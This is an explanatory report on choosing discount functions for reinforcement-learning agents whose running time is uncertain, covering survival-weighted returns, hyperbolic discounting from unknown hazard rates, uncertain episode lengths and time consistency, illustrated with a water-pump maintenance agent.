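# Time discounting in reward design for AI agents with uncertain running times

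## Rewards, horizons and discount factors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that collect reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Most actions have effects spread over many later steps, so the designer needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual rule is discounting, which counts a reward less the later it arrives. The discount factor is the number that sets how much less. Designers rarely know how long their agents will run, which makes this number harder to choose. An action that yields reward only after a year may be the best one available to an agent that will run for decades, but it is useless to an agent that will stop tomorrow.

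### The agent loop

An agent might maintain the pumps of a water plant. Each hour it reads the plant's condition (the state) from sensors, picks an action, such as leaving a pump running or taking it out for service, and receives a reward, such as the value of the water delivered minus the cost of repairs. The plant then moves to a new state and the loop repeats. The operator may switch the agent off in any hour, for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

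A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each situation. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, define it as a mapping from each state to a probability for every available action, so the choice of action may be random. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, lets the policy depend on the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The history matters when current readings are incomplete. For example, a pump that overheated twice this month may look healthy now.

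The return is the sum of rewards, weighted or not, that the agent is meant to maximise. This report uses standard notation, as does Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning*: *s* is a state, *a* an action, *r* a reward, π a policy and γ the discount factor. The reward that arrives *t* steps from now is $r_t$, so $r_0$ is the immediate reward.

Suppose the agent can overhaul a pump, which reduces its reward by 10 units immediately and adds 0.2 units in every later hour, with no other effects. Whether the agent should do it depends on how the designer defines the return.

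### Four objectives

Designers mostly choose among four definitions.

| Objective | What the agent maximises (in expectation) | When the overhaul pays |
|---|---|---|
| Total over a fixed number of steps | $r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$, with *T* known | More than 50 hours remain afterwards |
| Total until termination | The same sum, up to a stopping time that may be random | The expected number of remaining hours exceeds 50 |
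| Discounted reward | $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ | γ exceeds about 0.9804 |
| Average reward | The total over *T* steps divided by *T*, as *T* grows without limit | Always, and at any date |

With a fixed number of steps, the best action depends on how many steps are left. The agent should overhaul the pump with 200 hours to go and leave it alone with 40 to go, even if the pump is in the same condition. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example from basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. So the policy has to take into account the time left as well as the state, and the designer has to know *T*.

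The total reward until termination suits tasks that have a natural end, such as a game or a single repair job. It does not work for tasks that may never end. If the pump agent runs forever, a policy that earns 1 unit an hour and one that earns 2 both have an infinite total, so the objective cannot rank them.

Average reward avoids an infinite total by dividing by the elapsed time. But a one-off penalty of 10 units averages to zero over an endless run, so the agent scores the same whether it overhauls the pump today or ten years from now. In control engineering, Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues (2024) object in *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* that averaging makes everything before the long run irrelevant and leaves several different policies tied for best.

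Discounting is another way to avoid an infinite total. It shrinks later rewards fast enough that their sum converges. Dewanto and Gallagher recount that Richard Bellman studied the discounted sum in 1957 and that David Blackwell took it up in 1962 to avoid infinite totals. The discounted sum is now the most popular objective in reinforcement learning.

Leike defines a discount function more generally, as any set of non-negative weights, one for each time step, whose sum is finite. A fixed horizon is then a discount function whose weights are equal up to step *T* and zero afterwards. The constant factor γ gives the exponential (or geometric) discount function, in which each weight is γ times the one before.

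### What γ means in steps

For γ below 1, the weights add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 the weights sum to 100. If no hourly reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a discounted return above 100, however long the agent runs. A reward's weight halves every 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. At γ = 0.999 the weights sum to 1,000 and the half-life is 693 steps.

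The half-life is a special case of what Leike calls the effective horizon, the shortest delay after which at most a chosen fraction ε of the total weight remains. For exponential discounting, that delay is $\log_\gamma \varepsilon$, rounded up, so setting ε to one half gives the half-life. The two measures agree because the weights from step *k* onwards are the original series multiplied by $\gamma^k$, so the weight of a single reward and the total weight of all rewards after it shrink at the same rate.

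| γ | Half-life (steps) | Sum of weights | Steps until 99% of the weight is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

The last column shows how far ahead an agent has to plan. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that looks 459 steps ahead and ignores everything later misses at most 1 unit of discounted reward out of a possible 100. People often use 1/(1−γ) as shorthand for the horizon, which is fine if it isn't treated as a cutoff, since at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its original weight.

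The overhaul's extra 0.2 units an hour are worth 0.2 × γ/(1−γ) in total. That is 1.8 units at γ = 0.9, less than the cost of 10, and 19.8 units at γ = 0.99. So the agent refuses the overhaul at γ = 0.9 and accepts it at γ = 0.99, although the plant and the rewards are the same.

None of these numbers means anything until one knows how long a step is. Reinhardt and colleagues work through a plant that a controller adjusts once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. They suppose that the plant fails with the same probability, 1−γ, in every hour. Its chance of surviving *k* hours is then $\gamma^k$, and weighting each reward by the chance that the plant is still there to earn it gives exactly the discounted sum. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so

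$$\gamma^{175200} = 0.7, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.999998.$$

The half-life at this γ is about 39 years. Read the same way, an hourly γ of 0.99 would give the plant a chance of roughly 1 in 10^765 of lasting 20 years. A designer who chooses 0.99 is therefore almost certainly not basing it on the plant's expected lifetime.

For the same plant with the same chance of lasting, γ should be about 0.99995 if the controller acts once a day and about 0.99999997 if it acts once a minute. Speeding up a control loop without adjusting γ changes the agent's objective. Suppose the pump agent moves from hourly to one-minute steps and keeps γ = 0.99. The half-life falls from 69 hours to 69 minutes, and the benefit of the overhaul falls from 19.8 units to about 0.33, so the agent stops overhauling pumps.

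I would not lean too hard on the plant's exact figure.

If a plant has a 30% chance of failing within 20 years, a constant hourly risk implies an average life of 56 years, but real machinery wears out sooner. Reinhardt and colleagues themselves call exponential discounting a coarse model of a finite lifetime. Their broader conclusion that long-lasting engineering systems call for discount factors very close to 1 is safer. They also reach it by treating the discount as a financial return on investment. An interest rate of 5% a year corresponds to an hourly γ of about 0.999994.

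### Reasons to discount

Designers discount for four main reasons. One is mathematical convenience. Discounting keeps the sum of infinitely many rewards finite, and it makes the standard planning algorithms converge. These algorithms repeatedly revise their estimates of each state's value, and each pass shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size.

Another reason to discount future rewards is that someone may shut the robot down or its engine may fail, and a reward that arrives after that is worth nothing to the agent's designer.

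Designers may also prefer earlier reward, as an investor prefers to be paid sooner because the money can earn interest. A discount factor of γ = 0.99 implies an interest rate of about 1% per step.

Finally, discounting can make learning easier. Distant rewards depend on many chance events, so giving them less weight makes the agent's estimates less noisy but adds some bias.

The chance of a shutdown is part of the agent's situation, and a preference for earlier reward is part of what the designer wants, so both belong in the statement of the problem. Convergence and ease of learning concern the method of solving it. Dewanto and Gallagher separate environments with an inherent discount from those where the designer adds an "artificial" γ as part of the algorithm. An artificial γ is a setting, like the size of a learning step, and the designer may not want the agent to neglect the future at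 all.

Suppose the water company's own objective uses the plant's γ of 0.999998, at which the overhaul brings in about 98,000 units for a cost of 10. If an engineer trains the agent with γ = 0.9 so that it learns faster, the agent will never overhaul a pump. With γ = 0.99 the agent makes the right decision, even though its horizon is still thousands of times shorter than the company's. An artificial discount does harm only where it changes the best action, which in this toy problem happens when γ is below about 0.9804. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this critical value is hard to find in realistic problems. In their tests of a standard learning algorithm, higher values of γ slowed convergence and lower ones produced worse policies.

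### Samuelson's formula and his doubts about it

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the exponential formula in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility". *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) presents a discrete-time version, in which a person multiplies the utility of consumption *k* periods ahead by $1/(1+\rho)^k$, where ρ is the discount rate. The discount factor γ equals 1/(1+ρ).

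Writers before Samuelson treated the motives for discounting separately. Frederick and colleagues cite the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 listed the uncertainty of life among the causes of low saving and remarked that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts. Samuelson's model combines such motives into one parameter. Frederick and colleagues try to separate them again, using "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence and "time preference" only for wanting utility sooner rather than later. By these definitions, an agent whose designer discounts because of a possible shutdown engages in time discounting without having a time preference.

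*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues from a close reading that Samuelson wanted to measure utility and used choices over time to do so, not to lay down a rule for rational planning. He assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He also called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of utility, and he disavowed any connection between his utility and welfare. Frederick and colleagues attribute the formula's later success to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest, not to evidence that it was true.

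The complaint about arbitrariness is somewhat weaker for artificial agents, because a designer can build an agent to maximise any chosen sum and does not have to describe a creature that already exists. The warning about welfare still applies fully, since an agent can maximise a discounted sum without that sum being a good measure of what anyone wants from the agent. The formula's long history in economics is not a reason to use it.

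Three kinds of evidence bear on which discount suits an agent whose running time is unknown. Proofs show what follows from stated assumptions, for example that a constant risk of stopping yields an exponential discount, but not whether a real agent faces a constant risk. Experiments with small agents use simulated worlds where researchers can often compute the best policy and measure how far an agent trained with each discount falls short of it, though a result from a grid of a few dozen squares may not hold elsewhere. Nobody can compute the best policy for large language models, so researchers have to work from how developers train the models and how the models then behave.

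## Uncertain running time as a reason to discount

Reinhardt and colleagues' plant fails with the same probability in every hour, so its discount factor is constant. Few designers know such a probability exactly, and some know only that the agent will eventually stop. The same reasoning still gives them a discount function, but usually not an exponential one.

### From a risk of stopping to a discount

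The survival function S(t) is the probability that the agent is still running at time *t*. Suppose the pump agent earns $r_t$ in hour *t* if it is still running and nothing if it has stopped. At the start, the expected value of that reward is $S(t)\,r_t$, and the expected total is

$$S(0)\,r_0 + S(1)\,r_1 + S(2)\,r_2 + \dots$$

This is a discounted sum weighted by the survival function. It assumes the designer is risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of 10 units as much as 5 units for certain.

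The hazard rate λ is the risk per unit of time that the agent stops, given that it is still running. Of all the agents still running at time *t*, a fraction $[S(t)-S(t+dt)]/S(t)$ stops during the next short interval *dt*. Dividing by *dt* and letting the interval shrink gives

$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)} = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln S(t).$$

If the hazard is a known constant, ln S(t) starts at zero and falls by λ in every unit of time. Therefore

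$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = \gamma^t, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\lambda}.$$

A hazard of 0.05 an hour corresponds to γ ≈ 0.951, or a 4.9% chance of stopping in each hour.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this link holds for whole decision problems. It compares an agent that never stops and discounts by γ with an agent that does not discount but stops with probability 1−γ at each step. Every policy has the same expected return for both agents, whatever the starting state and first action. The risk of stopping multiplies the probability of each move by γ, so it multiplies the probability of being in any given state after *t* moves by $\gamma^t$. Discounting multiplies the reward in that state by $\gamma^t$ instead, which gives the same expected return.

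The equivalence explains why the overhaul's thresholds of 50 expected hours and γ ≈ 0.9804 agree. An agent that stops with probability 1 − 0.9804 each hour will run for another 50 hours on average.

An engineer can easily count the same risk twice. If a simulator ends 1% of its remaining runs each hour and the engineer also sets γ = 0.99, a reward at hour *t* gets the weight 0.99ᵗ × 0.99ᵗ, equivalent to a discount factor of 0.9801. The overhaul's benefit drops from 19.8 units to 9.85, slightly less than its cost of 10, so the agent stops overhauling pumps.

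### When nobody knows the hazard

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, started from experiments on time preference in which the subjects' choices fit a hazard that falls with increasing delay, but not an exponential discount. Sozou showed that a constant hazard can also explain these choices, as long as the person who discounts does not know how high it is.

The derivation needs a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes the designer's beliefs about the hazard before the agent starts. Sozou used an exponential prior with mean κ, in which low hazards are more probable than high ones:

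$$p(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}.$$

For each possible λ, the chance of surviving to time *t* is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaging over the prior gives

$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{\kappa}\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+1/\kappa)}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{1}{t+1/\kappa} = \frac{1}{1+\kappa t}.$$

This is hyperbolic discounting. An average of exponential curves with different rates is not itself an exponential curve.

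Other priors give other discount functions. If every hazard between 0 and *m* is equally likely, the mean hazard is *m*/2 and the weight is

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-mt}}{mt}.$$

A gamma prior has a density proportional to $\lambda^{a-1}e^{-\lambda/b}$, where *a* sets its shape and *b* its scale, and its mean is *ab*. The same integration gives

$$S(t) = (1+bt)^{-a}.$$

When *a* = 1, the gamma prior is Sozou's exponential prior and the weight is the hyperbola. As *a* grows with the mean fixed, the prior narrows around its mean and the weight approaches the exponential discount function.

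The table compares four states of belief that all have a mean hazard of 0.05 per step.

| Belief about the hazard | Weight at step 1 | Step 20 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.05 | 0.951 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Gamma prior, *a* = 2, *b* = 0.025 | 0.952 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.0015 |
| Uniform prior from 0 to 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Exponential prior, κ = 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

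The weights are nearly equal at step 1, but at step 100 a reward's weight under the hyperbola is about 25 times its weight under the known hazard.

To see why, suppose an operator starts 1,000 agents, half of them with a hazard of 0.01 and half with a hazard of 0.09. After 20 steps about 409 of the low-hazard agents and 83 of the high-hazard agents are still running. After 100 steps about 184 low-hazard agents remain and almost certainly no high-hazard ones. If all 1,000 agents had a hazard of exactly 0.05, about 368 would reach step 20 and only 7 would reach step 100. Agents with high hazards stop early, so the survivors are mostly agents whose hazard was low all along. Under Sozou's prior the average hazard among survivors is κ/(1+κt), which falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.025 at step 20 and 0.008 at step 100. (An agent that reaches step 100 has therefore learned something about its own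 hazard, and the weights in the table apply only to a plan judged from the start.)

For any prior over the hazard, uncertainty gives later rewards more weight than they would have if the hazard were known to equal the prior's mean. In the example, lowering the hazard from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 0.45 to the chance of reaching step 20, while raising it to 0.09 subtracts only 0.20.

Uncertainty raises the weight on every future step if the mean hazard is held fixed, but an operator's records are more likely to show the average running time. A known hazard of 0.05 gives an average running time of 20 steps, and so does a gamma prior with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.05, whose mean hazard is 0.1. At step 20, the weight is 0.25 under the prior and 0.37 under the known hazard. At step 100, it is 0.028 under the prior and 0.007 under the known hazard. When the average running time is fixed, uncertainty therefore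 lowers the weight on intermediate steps and raises it on distant ones.

At very long delays, only the lowest hazards in the prior matter. The weight approaches 10/*t* under the uniform prior and 20/*t* under the exponential prior, where 10 and 20 are the densities that the two priors give to a hazard of zero. A designer who is certain that the hazard is at least 0.001 gets weights no higher than $e^{-0.001t}$, which is below 0.00005 at step 10,000. The discount function at very long delays is therefore hard to justify from data, because it depends on how likely the designer thinks it is that the agent almost never stops, and records covering a few hundred steps provide very little evidence about that.

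### Starting from the running time itself

A designer can leave out the hazard altogether and start from a distribution of running times. Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, study an agent that works through many episodes, such as users' visits to an online platform. Chance fixes the length *H* of each episode at its start, and the agent finds out the length only when the episode ends. The agent's goal is the plain sum of rewards. A reward at step *h* counts in every episode that lasts at least *h* steps, so the expected total for one episode is

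$$\sum_{H} P(H)\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H) = \sum_{h\ge 1} P(H \ge h)\,r_h.$$

The weight on the reward at step *h* is the probability that the agent runs for at least *h* steps. Exponential discounting, hyperbolic discounting and a fixed horizon are all special cases of this weighting.

For example, the water company may be waiting to hear whether it has won a 40-hour contract or a 200-hour one, and may consider the two equally likely. The weight is then 1 up to hour 40, 0.5 from hour 41 to hour 200, and 0 after that. Planning for the average length of 120 hours would be wrong, because it would give full weight to a reward in hour 100 and none to a reward in hour 150, when both should get 0.5.

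Conversely, any discount function that starts at 1, never rises and eventually falls to zero defines a probability of stopping at each step, equal to the drop from one weight to the next. A designer can use this to check which running times a chosen discount function implies.

#### Learning without knowing the length

The agent also has to learn how its actions affect its environment, because the weights don't include that information. Mandal and colleagues measure the reward lost during this learning as regret, the total reward that the agent loses over *N* episodes compared with the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than *N*, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

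The algorithm first picks a cut-off step after which the remaining weights add up to very little. It then calculates the value of actions at each step, working backwards from the cut-off. The value of an action at step *h* is its immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next step. The discount factor is P(H ≥ h+1)/P(H ≥ h), the chance that an episode which has reached step *h* will run for another step. The algorithm also adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them.

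For exponential weights, Mandal and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{states}\times\text{actions}\times N}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 makes this bound about 32 times larger. For weights of the form $h^{-p}$ the bound grows as $N^{p/(2p-1)}$, or $N^{2/3}$ at *p* = 2. An agent that has to estimate the distribution of lengths from the episodes it has seen gets the same bound for exponential weights, again apart from logarithmic factors. For polynomial weights with *p* of at least 2, its bound is weaker and grows as $N^{(p+1)/(2p)}$ once *N* is large enough. At *p* = 2 this is $N^{3/4}$.

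These guarantees concern the very long run. The guarantee for exponential weights requires at least states³ × actions/(1−γ)⁴ episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.99, that is 400 trillion episodes.

The bounds also hold only against the best policy that does not know the episode lengths. Mandal and colleagues state a lemma that would extend them to a planner that knows each episode's length in advance, but a small example contradicts it. Suppose half of all episodes last one step and half last two, and the agent must choose between 0.6 units at step 1 and 1 unit at step 2. A planner that knows the length takes 0.6 in the short episodes and 1 in the long ones, for an average of 0.8. The best policy without that knowledge always takes the 0.6, because waiting earns only 0.5 on average. However much the agent learns, it therefore averages at least 0.2 less per episode than the informed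 planner.

Mandal and colleagues also ran a small test on Taxi, a simulated 5 × 5 grid where a driver picks up and delivers a passenger. They averaged results over 10 runs of 100 episodes each. With γ = 0.95, the average episode lasts 20 steps. In that setting, their algorithm had lower regret than versions of a standard algorithm that assumed a fixed length of 10, 20 or 30 steps, so even assuming the correct average length was worse than using the right weights. With polynomial weights, their algorithm only matched the best fixed-length version.

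#### Why the plain hyperbola drops out

The sum of the weights P(H ≥ h) is the expected running time. Mandal and colleagues require this sum to be finite so that the best policy is well defined. This condition allows weights of $h^{-p}$ for any *p* above 1 but excludes the hyperbola 1/(1+h), whose weights have an infinite sum. The guarantee weakens as *p* approaches 1, and at *p* = 1.1 the bound contains a constant factor of 10¹¹.

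Under Sozou's prior with κ = 0.05, half of all agents stop by step 20 and every agent stops eventually, but the expected running time is infinite. An agent with hazard λ runs for 1/λ steps on average, and the prior puts enough probability on hazards near zero to make the average of 1/λ infinite. The expected running time is also infinite under the uniform prior, which has positive density at hazards arbitrarily close to zero. Under a gamma prior, it is finite if *a* exceeds 1.

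The pump overhaul, at a cost of 10 units for 0.2 more an hour, shows what difference this makes.

- With a hazard known to be 0.05, the later benefits are worth 3.9 units, so the agent should refuse.
- With the gamma prior from the table (*a* = 2, *b* = 0.025), they are worth 7.9 units, so it should still refuse.
- With the exponential prior, the weighted benefits pass 10 units after about 230 hours and keep growing without limit, so it should accept.

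The mean hazard is the same in all three cases. In the last case, the agent should also accept an overhaul that requires giving up 1,000 units, because the weighted benefits would exceed that amount after roughly 10¹¹⁰ hours. No designer should use the hyperbola over so long a period, because the result depends on the mathematical form of the prior at hazards near zero, where the designer has no evidence.

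The designer can easily keep the sum finite by setting a latest possible date, such as the end of the plant's life, and giving later rewards zero weight. Adding a small known hazard $\lambda_0$ to the unknown one also works, and makes the weight $e^{-\lambda_0 t}/(1+\kappa t)$. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that hyperbolic values can be infinite even when rewards are bounded, and restrict their analysis to tasks whose episodes end. With any of these changes, the hyperbola remains a reasonable approximation over moderate delays.

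### When the date of the reward is uncertain

An uncertain hazard is not the only possible source of hyperbolic choices. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, assume a known hazard and make the reward's date of arrival uncertain. Their example is a blackbird waiting at a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. Crows may strip the bush first, at a constant hazard *r*. The fruit will most likely ripen at time *T*, but at any earlier moment there is a chance *q* per unit of time that it ripens early. If the fruit is worth *V*, the expected value of waiting is

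$$\left[\int_0^T q\,e^{-rt}\,dt + (1-qT)\,e^{-rT}\right]V.$$

The integral covers fruit that ripens early, and the other term covers fruit that ripens on time. With *r* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.02 per hour, fruit due in 10 hours has a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.61 if it could not ripen early. For fruit due in 20 hours, the weight is 0.47 instead of 0.37. The chance of early ripening adds more weight to the more distant fruit, because that fruit has more time to ripen early and avoids more of the risk if it does.

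This can change the bird's choice. Suppose raspberries worth 10 units are due in 10 hours and blackberries worth 15 are due in 20, and the bird can watch only one bush. If the ripening times were certain, the raspberries would be worth 6.1 units now and the blackberries 5.5. With possible early ripening, they are worth 6.4 and 7.1, so the bird should watch the blackberries. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that it may later be better for such a bird to switch to the smaller reward, because each hour without ripe fruit leaves less chance of early ripening. They extend the result to other distributions of arrival times, as long as the distant reward's chance of arriving early is not too much smaller than the near one's.

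Their argument gives a designer less reason to choose a hyperbolic discount than Sozou's does. The bird in their model discounts exponentially at rate *r*. Its choices look hyperbolic only to an observer who knows when the fruit is due and ignores the chance that it ripens early. An agent whose model of the world includes uncertain arrival times can make the same choices with an ordinary γ. If the pump agent is waiting for a spare part that may arrive early, the designer should add the possible delivery dates to the agent's model and keep the discount function unchanged.

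### What the derivations assume

All the derivations that use survival as the weight assume that rewards arriving after the agent stops have no value. This suits a trading program that can earn nothing once it is off. It may not suit the pump agent, since an overhauled pump keeps delivering more water after the operator replaces the agent with another program. If the agent has a known hazard of 0.05, weighting by the agent's survival makes the overhaul worth 3.9 units, even though the pump may serve the company for years. A company that cares about the water should use the pump's survival function instead. The designer therefore has to decide which event makes later rewards worthless before choosing a hazard.

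The derivations also assume that the agent's actions do not affect when it stops. In Fedus and colleagues' proof, the risk of stopping reduces the probability of every move by the same factor, whatever the agent does. If neglecting the pumps made a shutdown more likely, each policy would have its own survival function, and no single discount function could rank all the policies. Fedus and colleagues mention this as a limit of their model.

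Sozou's result further requires the hazard to be unknown but fixed for the whole run. In the version by Fedus and colleagues, the environment draws one hazard at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Suppose instead that it drew a new hazard from the exponential prior at every step, independently of the earlier ones. The chance of surviving any one step would be 1/(1+κ), and the chance of surviving *t* steps would be

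$$S(t) = \left(\frac{1}{1+\kappa}\right)^t.$$

That is again an exponential discount. With κ = 0.05, the weight at step 100 is 0.008, close to the 0.007 for a known hazard and far below the 0.17 for the hyperbola. Uncertainty about the hazard slows the decline only if the hazard persists, because survivors tend to have a low hazard only in that case.

Real risks often lie in between. An agent on an unreliable server faces roughly the same risk of stopping every hour until someone replaces the server, after which the risk is different. A machine that wears out faces a rising risk, which can cancel the fall in average hazard among survivors. In both cases, the weight on a reward at a given step is still the probability that the agent will be running at that step, provided its actions don't affect that probability. A designer with records of many earlier agents can estimate the probability directly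 as the share still running at each step, but only up to the longest run in the records.

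## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plan

The survival weights derived so far suit a plan the agent makes when it starts. An agent that runs for months replans many times, and the rewards ahead are closer each time. If it then weighs those rewards differently, it may abandon a plan after doing the early work but before collecting the reward.

### Time consistency and Strotz's result

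Suppose the pump agent plans once a day. Let $d_k(t)$ be the weight it gives on day *k* to a reward arriving on day *t*, with both days counted from the start of the run. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) calls these weights time consistent if planning again never changes the plan. More exactly, in every environment and after every history, the action that is best by today's weights must also have been best for that situation by the weights of every earlier day.

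A sliding discount depends only on the delay, so $d_k(t) = w(t-k)$ for a single function *w*, and the agent applies the same list of weights at every step. Agents that always look 50 steps ahead and agents with a constant γ both have sliding discounts. An age-dependent discount may give the same delay a different weight as the agent ages.

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only sliding discount that is time consistent. (The extreme cases count as exponential here: γ = 1, where all rewards weigh the same, and γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts.)

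An agent that discounts exponentially keeps to its plan. Suppose it can have 100 units on day 30 or 110 units on day 31, and γ = 0.95 per day. On day 30 it compares 100 with 110 × 0.95 = 104.5, so it waits. On day 0 both values are multiplied by 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21, so the second is still larger and the agent also plans to wait. Samuelson noticed this property of his formula, remarking that the results stay the same whether a person discounts from the beginning of the period or from the present moment (quoted in Hernández and Possamaï, 2021, *Me, myself and I*).

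### The rescaling theorem

Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to weights that change with the agent's age. They proved that a set of weights is time consistent exactly when, for every day *k*, there is a positive constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d_k(t) = \alpha_k\, d_0(t) \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

In other words, the weights at any age must be the original weights, all multiplied by the same number.

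One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays best.

For the other half, suppose that the weights of two dates, $t_1$ and $t_2$, change by different factors between day 0 and day *k*. Suppose also that the agent's only decision is between a reward $r_1$ on day $t_1$ and a reward $r_2$ on day $t_2$. Because the ratio between the two weights changes, one can choose the rewards so that $r_1$ is worth more by the day-0 weights and $r_2$ is worth more by the day-*k* weights. The agent then changes its mind, so its weights are not time consistent. Time consistency therefore requires all the weights to change by the same factor.

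Strotz's result follows from the theorem. With a sliding discount, a reward on day *t* has weight $w(t)$ on day 0 and $w(t-1)$ on day 1. The theorem requires $w(t-1) = \alpha_1 w(t)$ for every *t*, so each weight is the same fraction $\gamma = 1/\alpha_1$ of the one before it.

Under the theorem, designers can choose any weights for future dates, as long as each date keeps its weight over time or all the weights change in proportion. For example, if the water plant will close on day 365, the designer can use a fixed horizon that ends on that day, which Lattimore and Hutter call fixed-lifetime discounting. The agent then looks 65 days ahead on day 300 and one day ahead on day 364. An agent that always looks 365 days ahead has an inconsistent discount, because the end of its window moves forward by a day every day.

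### An agent that waits forever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example of how badly an agent with a moving window can do. The agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward. Stopping at step *t* gives a reward of (t+1)/(t+2), which grows slightly with each step of waiting but never reaches 1.

| Stop at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
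| Value at the start with γ = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.583 | 0.547 |

An agent with a two-step window gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. At step 0 it can collect a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits, intending to stop at step 1. At step 1 it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. It makes the same decision at every step and never collects a reward.

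An agent with γ = 0.9 plans at the start to stop at step 2, where the discounted value is highest. When it gets there, stopping is worth 0.75 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so it stops.

Lengthening the window does not help. With a window of 1,000 steps, the best stopping time is always the last step in the window, which moves later as the agent advances, so the agent never reaches it. An agent with a fixed lifetime of only three steps does better because it stops at step 2 and collects 0.75.

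Game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they also use a moving window. Lattimore and Hutter observe that this rarely causes serious problems, presumably because few games reward delay in this way. An inconsistent discount can also be harmless in the stopping problem. For example, an agent that restarts a hyperbolic discount with κ = 0.2 at every step initially plans to stop at step 1, and does so. A discount is time-consistent only if the agent keeps to its plan in every environment, so a designer may test an agent with an inconsistent discount in many environments before finding one where it changes its mind.

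### Whether hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent

Strotz's result rules out a hyperbolic discount function that the agent restarts from the present at each moment. Many writers conclude that all hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent. Sozou derives a hyperbola from an unknown hazard rate, and whether that conclusion applies to it depends on how the agent changes its discount weights as time passes.

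Suppose the pump agent's mean hazard is κ = 0.2 per day at the start. It can finish a repair on day 30 for 100 units, or do a more thorough job and finish on day 31 for 110. On day 0 the two options are worth

$$\frac{100}{1+0.2\times 30} = 14.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{110}{1+0.2\times 31} = 15.3,$$

so the agent plans to do the thorough job.

If the agent restarts its discount each day, then on day 30 the 100 units are immediate and the 110 units are one day away. The later reward is then worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the agent drops its plan and takes the 100. Economists call this a preference reversal. On day 0, day 31 has 97% of the weight of day 30, but after the restart this falls to 83%, so any later reward between about 103 and 120 units would produce the same reversal.

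The restart is a mistake if κ describes uncertainty about the hazard. The value 0.2 was the designer's estimate before the agent had run at all. By day 30, survival itself is evidence of a low hazard. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior for each hazard λ by the chance of surviving *s* days under that hazard:

$$p(\lambda \mid \text{running on day } s) \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda/\kappa}\, e^{-\lambda s} = e^{-\lambda(1/\kappa + s)}.$$

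This is again an exponential distribution, and its mean is the familiar average hazard among survivors,

$$\kappa_s = \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa s}.$$

On day 30 the mean hazard is 0.2/7 ≈ 0.0286. The agent then values the 110 units at 110/1.0286 = 106.9, which is more than 100, so it waits as planned.

The updated weights satisfy the rescaling theorem. On day *s*, a reward on day *t* has a delay of *t* − *s*, and its weight is

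$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa_s (t-s)} = \frac{1+\kappa s}{1+\kappa t} = (1+\kappa s)\, d_0(t).$$

The constant $\alpha_s$ is 1 + κs, which equals 7 on day 30. Multiplying the day-0 values of 14.3 and 15.3 by 7 gives 100 and 106.9, apart from rounding. So hyperbolic discounting that comes from an unknown hazard is consistent if the agent updates on having survived, but not if it restarts the hyperbola.

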